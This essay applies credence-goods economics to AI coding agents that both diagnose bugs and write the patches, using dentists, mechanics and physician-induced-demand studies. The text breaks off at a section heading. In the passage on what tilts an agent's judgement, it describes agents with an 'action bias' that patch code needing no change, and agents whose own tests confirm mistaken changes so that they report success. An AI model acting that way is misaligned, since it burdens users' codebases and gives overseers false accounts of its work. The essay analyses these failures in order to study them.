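# When the agent that recommends an intervention also performs it

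## The two roles and why one party often holds both

A software maintenance agent is an AI program that looks after a company's code. When a user reports a bug, the agent reads the report, searches the code for a cause and decides whether the code is at fault. If so, it writes a patch, which is a change to the code meant to fix the fault. Several companies now sell such agents. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes one that starts on a schedule or in response to events in a code repository, without anyone prompting it. Each night it can look for failing tests, attempt a fix and open a draft pull request, a proposed code change that a person must still accept. Some teams have dropped this human approval. In the typical workflow described in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigates a bug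 report, writes a patch and submits it without human review.

A dentist also holds both roles. She looks at an X-ray, tells the patient that a molar has a cavity and fills it, perhaps within the hour. The patient cannot read the X-ray and has little choice but to trust her. Usually this goes well, but the same person decides that the tooth needs filling and earns the fee for filling it, so any bias in her judgement carries over into the treatment.

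For half a century, economists have asked whether this arrangement leads to needless or missed interventions in medicine and repair, and whether separating the two roles helps. Researchers have only recently begun to ask the same questions about AI.

### The terms

A party has a *joint role* when it both judges whether an intervention is necessary and carries it out. *Separation* means that the party judging need either does not perform the intervention or does not profit from it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of doctors and pharmacies: the doctor prescribes the drug, the pharmacist sells it, and the doctor makes nothing on the sale. A dental clinic could instead pay its dentists a fixed salary. The same dentist would still read the X-ray and drill the tooth, but an extra filling would not increase her pay.

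A *stake* is anything that the judging party, or whoever runs it, gains if the intervention goes ahead or if it is refused. For example, a dentist who is paid a fixed sum per patient per year saves time and materials each time she decides not to treat a tooth. With an AI agent, the stake normally belongs to the *operator*, the company or person that deploys the agent and collects the revenue from its work.

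Dentistry and bug-fixing are also both *credence goods*, services whose buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they got the one they needed. The term comes from Darby and Karni (1973), *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. By contrast, a shopper can inspect clothes before paying and judge wine after opening the bottle. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as brake shoes changed on time. A toothache also doesn't prove that the dentist missed something, because the tooth may have been in perfect condition at the last check-up.

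Dulleck and Kerschbamer make the same point with a car that will not start. It needs either oil or a new engine, and the mechanic supplies one or the other, which gives four combinations. In three of them the car runs and the customer drives away content, including the one where he has bought an engine for a car that wanted oil. He learns what he needed, and what he got, only when the car needed an engine and received oil. (Some economists also use the term for goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want and cannot check that they got it. That is a separate problem.)

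*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists software among its prime examples. The owner of a program can see that it runs after a patch, but only someone with the skill and time to read the code can tell whether it needed the patch. A company that hands maintenance to an agent is often trying to save that time.

Three things can go wrong with such a service, and Dulleck and colleagues illustrate all of them with a garage:

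- *Overtreatment* is doing more than the problem requires. The mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs to get back on the road, and charges for the extra time and material.
- *Undertreatment* is doing less than the problem requires. The owner gets a bill and a car that still does not run properly.
- *Overcharging* is billing for more than was done. The repair is the right one, but the mechanic also charges for a new filter that he never fitted.

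Overcharging leaves the car in the state it should be in and, at least at first, only moves money from the customer to the garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that it can do harm over time, when people who remember the last bill put off a repair or a medical check-up. Overtreatment is wasteful immediately, because the extra work costs more than it is worth to the client. In code, every needless change also adds a lasting burden, which programmers call technical debt, because later programmers must read, test and work around it.

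The terms "overtreatment" and "undertreatment" describe a result, whatever the expert intended. A dentist who misreads an X-ray and fills a healthy tooth has overtreated her patient, just as she would have if she had lied about it. Economists who write about credence goods mostly have fraud in mind, where the expert knows what the client needs and sells something else, but with AI agents honest mistakes may well be more common.

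### Why the roles are usually joined

One party often holds both roles despite this risk, mainly because one examination serves both tasks. Emons's example is a car's transmission. A mechanic has to open it to find out what is wrong, and it is cheapest to repair it there and then. The alternative is to put it back together, drive or tow the car to a second garage, and have somebody else open it again. Economists call such savings economies of scope. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that where these savings are large, expert and customer are in effect tied to each other as soon as the diagnosis is made. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, mention medical diagnoses that require an invasive procedure, where the cost of a second opinion becomes prohibitive.

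According to Chiu and Karni, Karni's original paper with Darby traced the problem to two things, the expert's superior knowledge and this saving from buying diagnosis and service together. The knowledge gap alone would do less damage, because a client could pay one expert for an opinion and another for the work.

Having one party do both also saves the client time. A patient whose dentist finds and fills the cavity in one visit takes one morning off work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer include this sort of effort in what they call the cost of diagnosis, which a customer incurs again with each further expert he consults.

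Combining the roles also makes it clearer who is responsible for a bad result. If one dentist finds a cavity, another fills it, and the tooth still aches a month later, the first can blame the filling and the second can blame the diagnosis, and the patient can't tell who is right. If one dentist did both, the patient at least knows whom to go back to.

Against all this stands the appeal of splitting the roles, which Emons calls perhaps the simplest way to ensure honest service. An expert who only diagnoses has no reason to recommend needless work, and an expert who only repairs may fix nothing except what the colleague has found. He attaches two conditions. The two experts must not collude, and buying the services separately must not cost much more than buying them together. (Economists have also built formal models of when prices alone can keep a joint expert honest.)

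The same savings exist for software agents, though they look smaller. An agent that has traced a bug has already read the relevant files and logs, which a newcomer would have to read again. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) presents this as the selling point of its agent, Devin, saying that most alert systems stop after detecting a problem and leave a person to reconstruct the context. But findings about code are easy to copy, so another agent can readily take over the repair. Sentry's *Autofix* shows how this can work. Autofix is part of Seer, the software-monitoring company's debugging agent. Seer always finds the cause and plans the solution itself, but a customer can have it pass both to an outside coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or GitHub's Copilot, which writes the fix.

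Handing the repair to an outside agent separates the party that judges from the party that performs with little extra work, but the benefit is less clear. The outside agent receives a plan based on Seer's judgment that the code needs a repair. If that judgment is wrong, the outside agent starts from the same mistake.

### What can tilt an AI agent's judgement

An agent's view of what needs doing can be biased towards or against action for at least three reasons: its operator earns money from interventions, its training rewarded acting, or it grades its own work.

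Sentry's price lists show how an operator's earnings can depend on what its agent decides. Sentry's *Pricing & Billing* describes an older scheme, for customers who subscribed before January 2026, that prices two steps separately. A scan, which picks out the incoming issues that a code change would probably fix, costs $0.003 at low volumes. A fix, which covers the full search for a cause, the new code and the pull request, costs $1.00, more than three hundred times as much. Once a customer has used up a monthly credit, Sentry receives more revenue for each additional issue that its scan marks as fixable and its agent then fixes. A fix also uses far more computing than a scan, so the gap in profit is presumably smaller than the gap in price. The price list is not evidence that anyone adjusted the scan to pass more issues.

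Customers who joined later pay $40 a month for each active contributor, meaning anyone who opens two or more pull requests in a connected repository. In an example from Sentry's *Manage Your Seer Spend*, a team with ten active contributors pays $400. The bill is the same whether Seer fixes three bugs that month or three hundred, so each additional fix uses Sentry's computing power without bringing in revenue, which gives Sentry a financial reason to have Seer do less. For customers who keep their code on GitLab, however, Sentry counts pull requests that Seer itself opens, so a busy agent can add a contributor to the bill. On 8 December 2026 Sentry moves to credits that customers spend as they use the agent. Its revenue will then depend on activity again, and how much will depend on how many credits a fix uses compared with a diagnosis.

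The agent does not need to know any of these prices. Operators write its instructions, set the threshold above which it acts and choose which version of the model to keep. If an operator tries two versions and keeps the one that brings in more money, the financial stake has shaped the agent's judgement, even if nobody intended needless repairs.

Training can produce a similar tendency even when no revenue is involved. Developers improve coding models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that the tasks in this stage overwhelmingly require a change to the code. A model that concludes nothing is wrong always fails such tasks. It therefore gets plenty of practice at turning bug reports into patches and almost none at *abstention*, the decision to make no change, whether or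 not that decision is correct. Gloaguen and colleagues call the resulting habit *action bias*, a tendency to intervene when leaving things alone would be right, and have built a test for it. Training could also push the other way. A developer who penalised every change that broke something, but never penalised a missed repair, would probably end up with an agent that avoids making changes.

The remaining source of bias is that the agent grades its own work. Cursor, which makes a widely used programming tool, advertises an agent that sorts bug reports overnight, finds the root cause, has a fix ready by morning and "verifies its own output". Such checks catch slips and broken tests, but they are much weaker at catching errors in the original judgement. Suppose the agent misreads a user's complaint, mistakes intended behaviour for a fault and changes it. The test it then writes will probably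 confirm that the program behaves in the new way, and the agent will report success. If the operator judges the agent by those reports, the error never leads to a correction.

An AI agent can overtreat even if it has no notion of price and doesn't want money or anything else. This can happen because its operator kept the version that sold more fixes, because its training never rewarded leaving code alone, or because its patches kept passing its own tests and so looked fine to everyone.

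The right remedy for needless patches depends on why they happen. If the reason is the operator's revenue, a flat fee or an independent party to judge need addresses the cause directly. If the reason is the model's training, a flat fee doesn't change the model, and an independent judge may not help much if it is a copy of the same model or a different model trained on the same kind of tasks.

### How much the agent may do alone

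The harm a biased judgement can do depends on whether the agent may only advise, may act once a person approves, or may act without approval.

Sentry lets its customers choose among settings that span part of this range. At "Stop after Root Cause", the agent names the cause and suggests no change. At "Stop after Plan", it proposes a fix, which is still advice. At "Stop after PR Drafted", the furthest automatic setting, it writes the change and opens a pull request, and people decide whether to merge it. This is action after approval. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a workflow in which an agent acts alone and the patch goes in without review.

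Sentry also limits which issues start the process automatically. An issue must have occurred at least ten times, including at least once in the past two weeks, and a separate model must rate it as reasonably fixable. The ten-occurrence rule is a rough test of whether an issue deserves attention. The fixability score measures how easy a repair would be, not whether the code needs one.

An agent that only advises can still have a stake in its recommendation if its operator also sells the repair. Requiring approval also has a weakness, because the person approving may have to rely on the agent's account of the problem. A dental patient similarly consents to a filling based on what the dentist has just told him. An engineer who reviews an agent's pull request finds a finished patch and the agent's explanation of why it was necessary. She can check fairly quickly whether the patch is well written,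 but to check whether the code needed it, she would have to repeat the investigation she delegated. Unless she does, she is relying on the agent's judgement that the patch was needed.

Some agents also choose how far to go in each case. Cognition says Devin can post a summary of what it found, tag the right person when an issue needs a human, or open a pull request "if the fix is clear". Devin judges whether the fix is clear, so if it leaned towards action, it would tend to leave its engineers with more finished patches and fewer open questions.

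## What economic theory predicts

Darby and Karni argued, mostly without formal modeling, that an expert will inflate a job until the extra profit no longer makes up for the risk that the client leaves and asks someone else. Dulleck and Kerschbamer later built a formal model that reproduces much of what economists had found since, and they reached a more hopeful conclusion. Under certain conditions, prices alone keep the expert honest in both roles, so separating them would only add cost. The model also shows what goes wrong when those conditions fail, and how much a separate diagnosis would then be worth.

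### The standard model

A client knows that he has a problem but not whether it is large or small. An expert can find out by examining him. She can then supply a large treatment, which solves either kind of problem, or a small one, which solves only the small kind. She posts both prices in advance, and the client sees them before deciding whether to come. If he comes, he accepts whatever she recommends.

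Dulleck and colleagues chose these numbers for a laboratory experiment, and other researchers have reused them:

- The problem is big or small with equal chance.
- A solution is worth 10 to the client. An unsolved problem leaves him with nothing.
- The large treatment costs the expert 6 and the small one costs her 2.
- A client who stays away gets 1.6, and so does an expert who has no client.
- Prices are whole numbers.

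A strong assumption here is that diagnosis is free and never wrong. If every client gets the treatment he needs, treatment costs 4 on average, so each visit creates 6 in value for the client and the agent to divide.

For a software agent, the large treatment could be a patch, and the small one could be a note telling the user that the program works as intended.

### What the expert does under each rule

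Two rules can restrain the expert. Under *verifiability*, the client can see which treatment he got, so the expert can charge only for that treatment. Under *liability*, the expert must solve the client's problem.

With neither rule, the expert gives every client the small treatment and charges for the large one. A client who foresees this expects a 50% chance of a solution, worth 5 on average. He gets 1.6 by staying home, so he will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At that price the expert earns only 1 and would rather not trade. The market breaks down, although each visit could have created 6 in value.

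*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), a study that puts both people and language models in these roles, analyzes a market where several experts compete and an expert without clients earns nothing. In this model, competition leads all the experts to charge 3 and brings clients back, but every client with a big problem still leaves with it unsolved.

Liability rules out undertreatment, and the expert gains nothing from overtreating, because a client who cannot see what she did will pay for the large treatment either way. When the small treatment is enough, she performs it, saves 4, and bills for the large one. Every client gets the right treatment, but the half who need only the small one are billed for the large one. Clients expect this and consider only the higher price. A lone expert can charge 8, which leaves the client 2 and earns the expert 4 on average. Competition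 lowers the price to 5.

Under verifiability, the expert can no longer bill for work she has not done, so she can cheat only by doing the wrong work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that overtreatment is a danger only where overcharging is impossible, because an expert who could bill for work she had not done would never pay for needless work.

Software maintenance is close to this verifiable case. A code repository records every change, so an agent can hardly bill for a patch it never wrote.

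### Why equal markups keep an expert honest

A verifiable expert's recommendation depends on her *markup*, the price of a treatment minus its cost to her. The table shows three pairs of prices. Waste is the shortfall from the value of 6 that an honest visit creates.

| Price of large / small | Markup on large / small | What the expert supplies | Client's average gain | Expert's average gain | Waste per client |
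|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 3 | 1 / 1 | What each client needs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 / 3 | 2 / 1 | Always the large treatment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 / 4 | 1 / 2 | Always the small treatment | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When the large treatment is priced at 7 and the small one at 3, the expert earns 1 on either, so she loses nothing by being honest. If the large price rises to 8, she earns more on the large treatment and sells it to everyone. The client still comes if he has no better offer, because a gain of 2 is better than staying at home. If the prices are 7 and 4, she earns more on the small treatment, and the client stays at home.

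An expert who sets her own prices has good reason to choose equal markups, because clients in this model can infer from the prices what she will be tempted to do and adjust what they will pay. Dulleck and colleagues calculate that a lone expert can charge 10 and 6 for the two treatments, still attract clients, and earn 4. If her prices tempt her to overtreat, she can charge at most 8 for a treatment that costs her 6, so she earns only 2 and bears the cost of the needless work herself. In Erlei's figures for competing experts, a client gains 5 from an expert who charges 7 and 3, but at most 3 from one who always overtreats.

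Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something like equal markups in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them. If liability and verifiability both hold, the expert cannot undertreat, so markups need not be equal as long as the large treatment earns her no more than the small one. Taxi fares work roughly like this, because the fixed charge for each ride gives the driver a reason to finish quickly and find another passenger.

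Sentry's older price list had equal markups only if running a fix cost the company about a dollar, the price it charged. Under the flat monthly fee, the model predicts that Sentry will run too few fixes unless the customer can hold it responsible for solving the problem.

### Where equal markups are not enough

Customers do not know what it costs Sentry to run a fix. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that it is "a very strong assumption" that clients know the expert's costs. Without knowing them, customers cannot tell which prices give the expert a reason to cheat, so an expert who posts 8 and 3 faces no penalty. The same problem arises when someone else, such as an insurer, fixes the prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that the fraud Darby and Karni described can persist only if prices are rigid in this way.

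Equal markups also leave the expert indifferent, and in the model an indifferent expert does the right thing by assumption. This seems reasonable for people, since even a slight dislike of cheating would be enough to keep them honest. It is less reasonable for an AI agent whose training rewarded patches, because with no financial reason to choose otherwise, the agent keeps patching out of habit.

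*Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) shows that a seller may offer different amounts of advice when clients differ. The 2006 survey describes how this leads to overtreatment when the seller has market power. The seller charges a high price for an honest diagnosis to clients who probably have a small problem, and offers the others the large treatment at a bargain price with no real diagnosis, even though some of them don't need it.

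Finally, the standard model ends after one visit. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lets a client return if the problem persists, and fixes prices so that the large treatment is more profitable. A dishonest expert may then overtreat small problems and undertreat big ones. The cheap repair brings repeat business because the client accepts it readily and, when it fails, returns to the same expert, since finding another takes more effort. In this model, better diagnostic skill can increase deliberate undertreatment. An operator that charges for each attempt to fix a bug would face a similar temptation.

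### What a separate diagnosis is worth

Suppose the prices are fixed at 8 and 3, and the expert gives everyone the large treatment. Half of her clients needed only the small one, which would have cost her 4 less, so she wastes an average of 2 per client. An independent diagnoser who is always right would prevent this waste, so separating diagnosis from treatment is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 to the cost of each case. The added cost includes the second examination and the client's time.

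The threshold depends on these illustrative numbers. In general, it equals the share of clients with a small problem multiplied by the difference in treatment costs. A separate diagnosis is therefore worth up to 3.6 if nine clients in ten have a small problem, and up to 0.4 if one in ten does. If the expert overtreats only a quarter of the clients she could, she wastes 0.5 per client, so a separate diagnosis is worth at most 0.5. With honest prices of 7 and 3, it is worth nothing.

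At prices of 8 and 3, an honest diagnosis would cut the client's average bill from 8 to 5.5, so he would pay up to 2.5 for it. Of that, 2 is a real saving and 0.5 is profit that the expert loses. The client may therefore buy an independent opinion that costs slightly more than it saves overall.

Markets sometimes split the roles by themselves, even when the split isn't useful. Under liability without verifiability, competing experts charge one price for everything. If that price just covers their costs, it is 4, so people with small problems pay 4 for work that costs 2. A rival can undercut these experts by offering only small repairs. Clients try her first and go on to a full-service expert if the problem turns out to be big. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that this becomes profitable when an extra visit costs the client less than 2, the same threshold as before. They cite Asher Wolinsky's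 example of backyard garages that do minor repairs while certified dealers do everything. The rival diagnoses honestly, but the single-price experts were already giving everyone the right treatment, so the split only adds a second diagnosis for clients with big problems.

### When the adviser only advises

An adviser may profit from work it does not perform. For example, an operator could deploy one agent that only recommends repairs and sell the repairs through another. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much such an adviser can convey when talk is free and the listener cannot check what is said, which economists call *cheap talk*.

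*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual version and also puts language models in the adviser's role. For example, a program might need some share of its code rewritten, anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the share. The client wants to rewrite exactly that share, and the adviser wants him to rewrite that share plus a bias, *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the share the client rewrites and the share that party wanted.

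A biased adviser cannot credibly give exact advice. Suppose the bias is 0.12. If the client took the adviser's numbers at face value, an adviser who saw 0.30 would report 0.42. A client who knew this would subtract 0.12, and the adviser would then have reason to add more. The adviser can still credibly make a vague statement, such as "a little" or "a lot".

The boundary between the two statements must be the share *t* at which the adviser is indifferent between them. On hearing "a little", the client knows that the share lies between 0 and *t*, and rewrites the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing "a lot", he rewrites (1 + *t*)/2. An adviser who sees exactly *t* wants the client to rewrite *t* + *b*, so *t* + *b* must lie halfway between those two amounts. Solving for *t* gives 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.26 when *b* is 0.12. The adviser therefore says "a little" when the share is below 0.26 and "a lot"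 when it is above.

With a smaller bias, finer distinctions are possible. Each interval must be longer than the one before it by 4*b*, and all of them must fit between 0 and 1. The largest possible number of intervals is

N = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For *b* = 0.12, 2/*b* is 16.67, the square root of 17.67 is 4.20, and half of that minus one half is 1.60, which rounds up to 2. A bias of 0.04 allows four intervals and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or above only one is left, and the adviser's words carry no information. (The original proof contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it and confirmed the result.)

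The intervals also vary in width. An adviser who leans towards more work is fairly precise when recommending a little work and very vague when recommending a lot. If an agent is known to favour patching, its advice to leave the code alone deserves more weight than its advice to rewrite it.

Having someone else perform the repair does not by itself change the adviser's bias, *b*. If the adviser's operator still earns from the repair, the client gets advice just as coarse as before. Full honesty is possible only when *b* is zero, so when the adviser has a stake in the repair, separating the two roles is useful only if it removes that profit.

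### Who pays the diagnoser to look carefully

Darby and Karni suggested separating diagnosis from treatment as a remedy for fraud. Wolinsky objected in 1993 that this would raise a new problem, the diagnostician's own incentives. Bester and Dahm study that problem in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*. In their model, diagnosis takes effort, and nobody else can see whether the expert made it. Only the client knows whether a treatment worked, and he may lie about it. If the small treatment fails, he can return for the large one after a delay.

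Bester and Dahm prove that equal markups produce a real diagnosis only when diagnosis is free. At prices of 7 and 3, for example, the expert earns 1 on either treatment. If a proper diagnosis costs her 0.5, she earns 1 by guessing and 0.5 by diagnosing, so she guesses.

Something like a warranty works better for a joint expert. Suppose costs and benefits on a second visit count half as much as those on the first. The client pays 6 for the large treatment, or 3.5 for the small one with a free large treatment if it fails. The expert then earns nothing on average by guessing, whichever treatment she guesses. If she examines the problem first, she makes 1.5 on every small problem, or an average of 0.75 per client, so she will do so as long as the examination costs her less than 0.75.

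With the same numbers, a diagnosis is worth up to 2, but no contract can get an expert who both diagnoses and treats to make one if it costs her more than 0.75. To give her a stronger incentive to diagnose, the client would have to pay her less when the small treatment fails, which would give him a reason to report a failure that never happened.

Separation removes this obstacle, because money that the diagnoser loses can go to the person who does the treatment and not back to the client. Bester and Dahm's formula gives these payments for the example:

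| Outcome | Diagnoser receives | Treating expert receives | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large treatment at once | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Small treatment, which works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Small treatment, which fails, then the large one | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A diagnoser who looks carefully receives 6 on average, minus the cost of looking. One who guesses receives 4, whichever treatment he always prescribes. He will therefore look whenever it costs him less than 2, which is exactly when looking is worthwhile. Nobody has to detect overtreatment, because prescribing the large treatment for a small problem costs the diagnoser 4. The client pays 10 in every case, so he gains nothing by lying. Adding fixed fees can share out the gains, so the client need not give up the whole value of his solution.

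A diagnoser on a flat salary has no reason to recommend needless work, but he also has no reason to look closely. The same is true of an operator that earns a fixed fee for each bug its agent assesses. The client therefore pays for a careful diagnosis by making the diagnoser's income depend on the outcome. But that income must not include a share of the revenue from treatment.

Under the contract, the treating expert does best when the small treatment fails, because she then receives 10 for work whose cost counts as 5. She cannot cause that failure in the model, where she can only carry out the prescription and a sufficient treatment always works, but a real mechanic could deliberately botch the small repair.

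The arrangement fails if the two experts share fees. Bester and Dahm assume that the experts cannot pay each other in secret, and note that experts who could would behave like a joint expert. In the example, the pair together keep 10 minus the cost of treatment. They make 6.5 on average if they start every client on the small treatment without a diagnosis, but only 6 even if diagnosis is free and perfect. They therefore stop diagnosing, and half the clients have to come back. With ordinary prices of 8 and 3 and a salaried diagnoser, sharing fees would instead lead to overtreatment. The treating expert makes 1 more on each large job and can offer the diagnoser part of it for a referral. The client then pays for an independent diagnosis and still gets the needless treatment. Two AI agents run by one operator share fees from the start, because their earnings go to the same owner.

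Diagnostic mistakes also reduce the benefit. Bester and Dahm allow the diagnosis to be wrong some of the time, equally often for big and small problems. In the example, a mistake in either direction costs 4, so the diagnosis is worth 1.6 instead of 2 at an error rate of 10%, and 1 at an error rate of 25%. If a failed treatment can't be followed by a second attempt, missing a big problem costs 6, and the benefit disappears once the error rate reaches 40%. Separation still achieves the best outcome possible with such a diagnosis, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

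Bester and Dahm acknowledge limits to this result. They assume that splitting the roles adds no cost. They also report that Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Wolinsky reached the opposite conclusion in 2003. In that model, experts compete for clients who collect several opinions, all treatments cost the same, and the outcome stays inefficient even after separation. The case for separation also weakens when delay does less harm. If a second visit is no worse than a first, a warranty contract with an expert who does both jobs works just as well. This probably applies to many minor bugs, since a user can reopen the report if a simple fix fails.

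All of these models assume that the diagnoser responds to pay and that any errors are as likely to overstate a problem as to understate it. An agent with an action bias would mostly overstate problems. In the extreme case, it calls every problem big, so its diagnosis provides no information.

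## Do physicians create demand for their own services?

Economists have been testing these predictions on doctors since the 1970s, under the name *supplier-induced demand*. The usual definition, from the economist Thomas McGuire, is that a physician induces demand when she influences what care a patient wants "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient" (quoted in Johnson's review of the evidence, *Physician-Induced Demand*, 2014).

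McGuire's definition of induced demand depends on what the doctor believes. A surgeon who sincerely overrates an operation and talks patients into it is overtreating them but not inducing demand. A doctor who persuades a reluctant patient to have a necessary operation isn't inducing demand either, since that is part of a doctor's job. An AI agent that patches sound code out of habit is more like the sincere surgeon, so evidence of induced demand applies mainly to agents whose operators earn money from repairs.

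A high treatment rate does not prove that doctors induce demand. If surgeons in one town remove twice as many gallbladders per resident as surgeons in the next, their patients may be older or better insured, or the surgeons may have moved there because there was work. Johnson points out that even when patients get more care than they would ideally choose, their doctors need not have misled them. A doctor can offer a well-informed patient a package of care on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the patient may accept it because the alternative is no care at all.

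Economists test whether physicians create demand for their own services by looking for events that change what doctors earn without changing what patients need, then checking whether treatment changes too. They can't directly compare each treatment with what the doctor privately thought best, because nobody records that.

### More surgeons, more operations

When more surgeons share the same number of patients, each has less work and more reason to recommend an operation. Fuchs (1978), in *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*, tested this idea across 22 areas of the United States, using household surveys from 1963 and 1970. Surgeons may settle where people want more surgery, so he compared the number of operations in each area with a predicted number of surgeons rather than the actual one. He based the prediction on features that might attract surgeons for other reasons, such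 as city life and a thriving hotel trade.

Where the predicted number of surgeons was 10% higher, people had about 3% more operations. The mix also shifted towards operations that doctors considered less urgent. Fuchs doubted that the extra surgeons were just clearing a backlog, because the average surgeon performed 150 to 200 operations a year and considered 400 to 500 a full load.

The weak point is the prediction, because a pleasant city may attract both surgeons and people with generous insurance, who have more surgery wherever they live. In *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, Dranove and Wehner (1994) applied the same method to obstetricians and got the implausible result that more obstetricians cause more births. They said this was probably because the method had not separated differences in the supply of doctors from differences in demand, and because it dealt poorly with patients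 who travel to another area for care. Fuchs knew about the travel problem, and estimated that people outside metropolitan areas had about 30% of their operations in the cities. Given these problems, his 3% is weak evidence that surgeons create demand.

Changes in the law offer a better test. Some American states let nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, prescribe controlled drugs without a doctor's oversight. Currie, Li and Schnell, in *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, found that general practitioners responded to the new competition by prescribing more opioids and by more often combining them with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, which goes against prescribing guidelines. But some patients ask for these drugs, so a doctor who fears losing them may be giving in to demand rather than creating it.

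### When births fall

Between 1970 and 1982 the American birth rate fell by 13.5%, which reduced obstetricians' income. A caesarean paid about 40% more than a vaginal delivery and often took less time. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, Gruber and Owings (1994) therefore asked whether caesareans rose most in the states where births fell most.

They used records of more than 250,000 births and compared each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states could not have produced the result. A 10% fall in the birth rate was associated with a 0.97 percentage point rise in the share of births by caesarean. This design is much stronger than Fuchs's because births fell for reasons such as better contraception and later marriage, which have little to do with whether a particular baby needs a caesarean.

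The main objection is that when births become rarer, the remaining ones may be riskier. Gruber and Owings adjusted for the mother's age and checked birth weights and the proportion of first births in each state, and the effect hardly changed. But where births fell, doctors recorded more distress in mothers and babies. Those births may really have been more difficult, or doctors may have been recording diagnoses that justified an operation.

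Insurance data favor the financial explanation. For the same 10% fall in births, the caesarean rate rose by 1.15 points among women with private insurance, where the extra fee was largest, and by 0.65 points among uninsured women, who often could not pay. But Gruber and Owings acknowledge that they cannot rule out every alternative.

The effect was also small. By the study's figures for 1989, a 10% fall in births would cost a typical obstetrician about $9,700 a year, and the additional caesareans would recover about $940 of that. Falling births explain roughly 16% of the growth in caesareans among women who had not had one before.

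### When fees change

A cut in fees affects a doctor in two ways. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 bypass operations a year at $2,000 each, and the fee drops to $1,800. Bypasses now pay less relative to her other work, which gives her a reason to do fewer (the *substitution effect*). She is also $20,000 poorer, so additional income matters more to her and she has a reason to do more (the *income effect*). To recover 70% of the loss through bypasses alone, she would need to do about eight more a year.

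A substitution effect does not prove induced demand, because any business shifts towards work that pays better, even when its customers are fully informed. But in the standard theory, as Johnson explains, a business with informed customers does not sell more just because its owner has become poorer. If doctors sell more for that reason, they probably have some power over what patients ask for.

The clearest evidence that physicians respond to lost income by doing more procedures comes from heart surgeons. In 1987 Congress cut fees for procedures it considered overpriced, including bypass surgery, under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Winnie Yip studied 232 surgeons in New York and Washington State in 1987 and 1989. Those whose incomes fell sharply performed more bypasses, and more of the expensive operations that bypass four vessels instead of three. According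 to *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, a US government summary of her 1998 paper, they recovered about 70% of the lost income.

The surgeons did more bypasses on privately insured patients too. A substitution effect could explain that, since private patients had become relatively more profitable, but it cannot explain why the surgeons did more bypasses on Medicare patients at the lower fee. Johnson adds that the surgeons who lost the most income increased their volume the most.

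A blog post, Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on CABG Surgeries* (2010), raises several doubts about Yip's study. Some surgeons may have recorded three-vessel operations as four-vessel ones, which would be overcharging rather than overtreatment. Yip also did not measure what happened to alternative treatments. Medicare's bypass fees made up a large part of these surgeons' income, so doctors who depend less on the fees being cut would probably respond less.

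CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, expects doctors in general to respond to lower fees by providing more services, or more intensive ones. Its stated reasons are that patients know little about the care they need and pay little of its cost, and that medicine leaves room for different styles of practice.

Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found instead that doctors provide more care when fees rise. Medicare pays doctors more where costs are higher, and in 1997 it merged its 210 payment areas into 89, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others for purely administrative reasons. On average, a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide 3% more care, so the substitution effect outweighed any income effect.

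Doctors responded most to the fee changes in elective procedures such as cataract surgery, and very little in dialysis or cancer procedures, where need is clearer. Among patients with heart disease, Clemens and Gottlieb found no significant effect of the additional care on deaths or heart attacks, although their estimates are imprecise. Fees mostly rose in rural areas and fell in cities, so Clemens and Gottlieb adjusted for differing trends between the two that could distort the comparison.

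The two results are compatible if the size of the loss matters. Yip's surgeons lost a large part of their income, while most fee changes in 1997 were modest. Clemens and Gottlieb also followed doctors for several years, long enough for some to buy equipment such as MRI scanners in response to higher fees. Caesareans also rose when falling births reduced obstetricians' income. But Johnson describes a later study by Gruber and others in which caesareans among Medicaid patients rose by 8.4% when Medicaid raised its fee for the operation by 10%. Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, brings in only a small part of most doctors' earnings.

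A single fee reform can change both the mix and the volume of services that doctors provide. *Physician Induced Demand and Financial Incentives*, a study of a large change in fees, found that doctors shifted towards services that had become more profitable and also held more consultations, especially after a large loss of revenue. The additional volume accounted for most of the change in total costs.

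Paying an AI operator less for each fix would therefore not necessarily reduce needless fixes, because an operator that depends on the revenue might lower the threshold at which its agent acts.

### Patients who are harder to persuade

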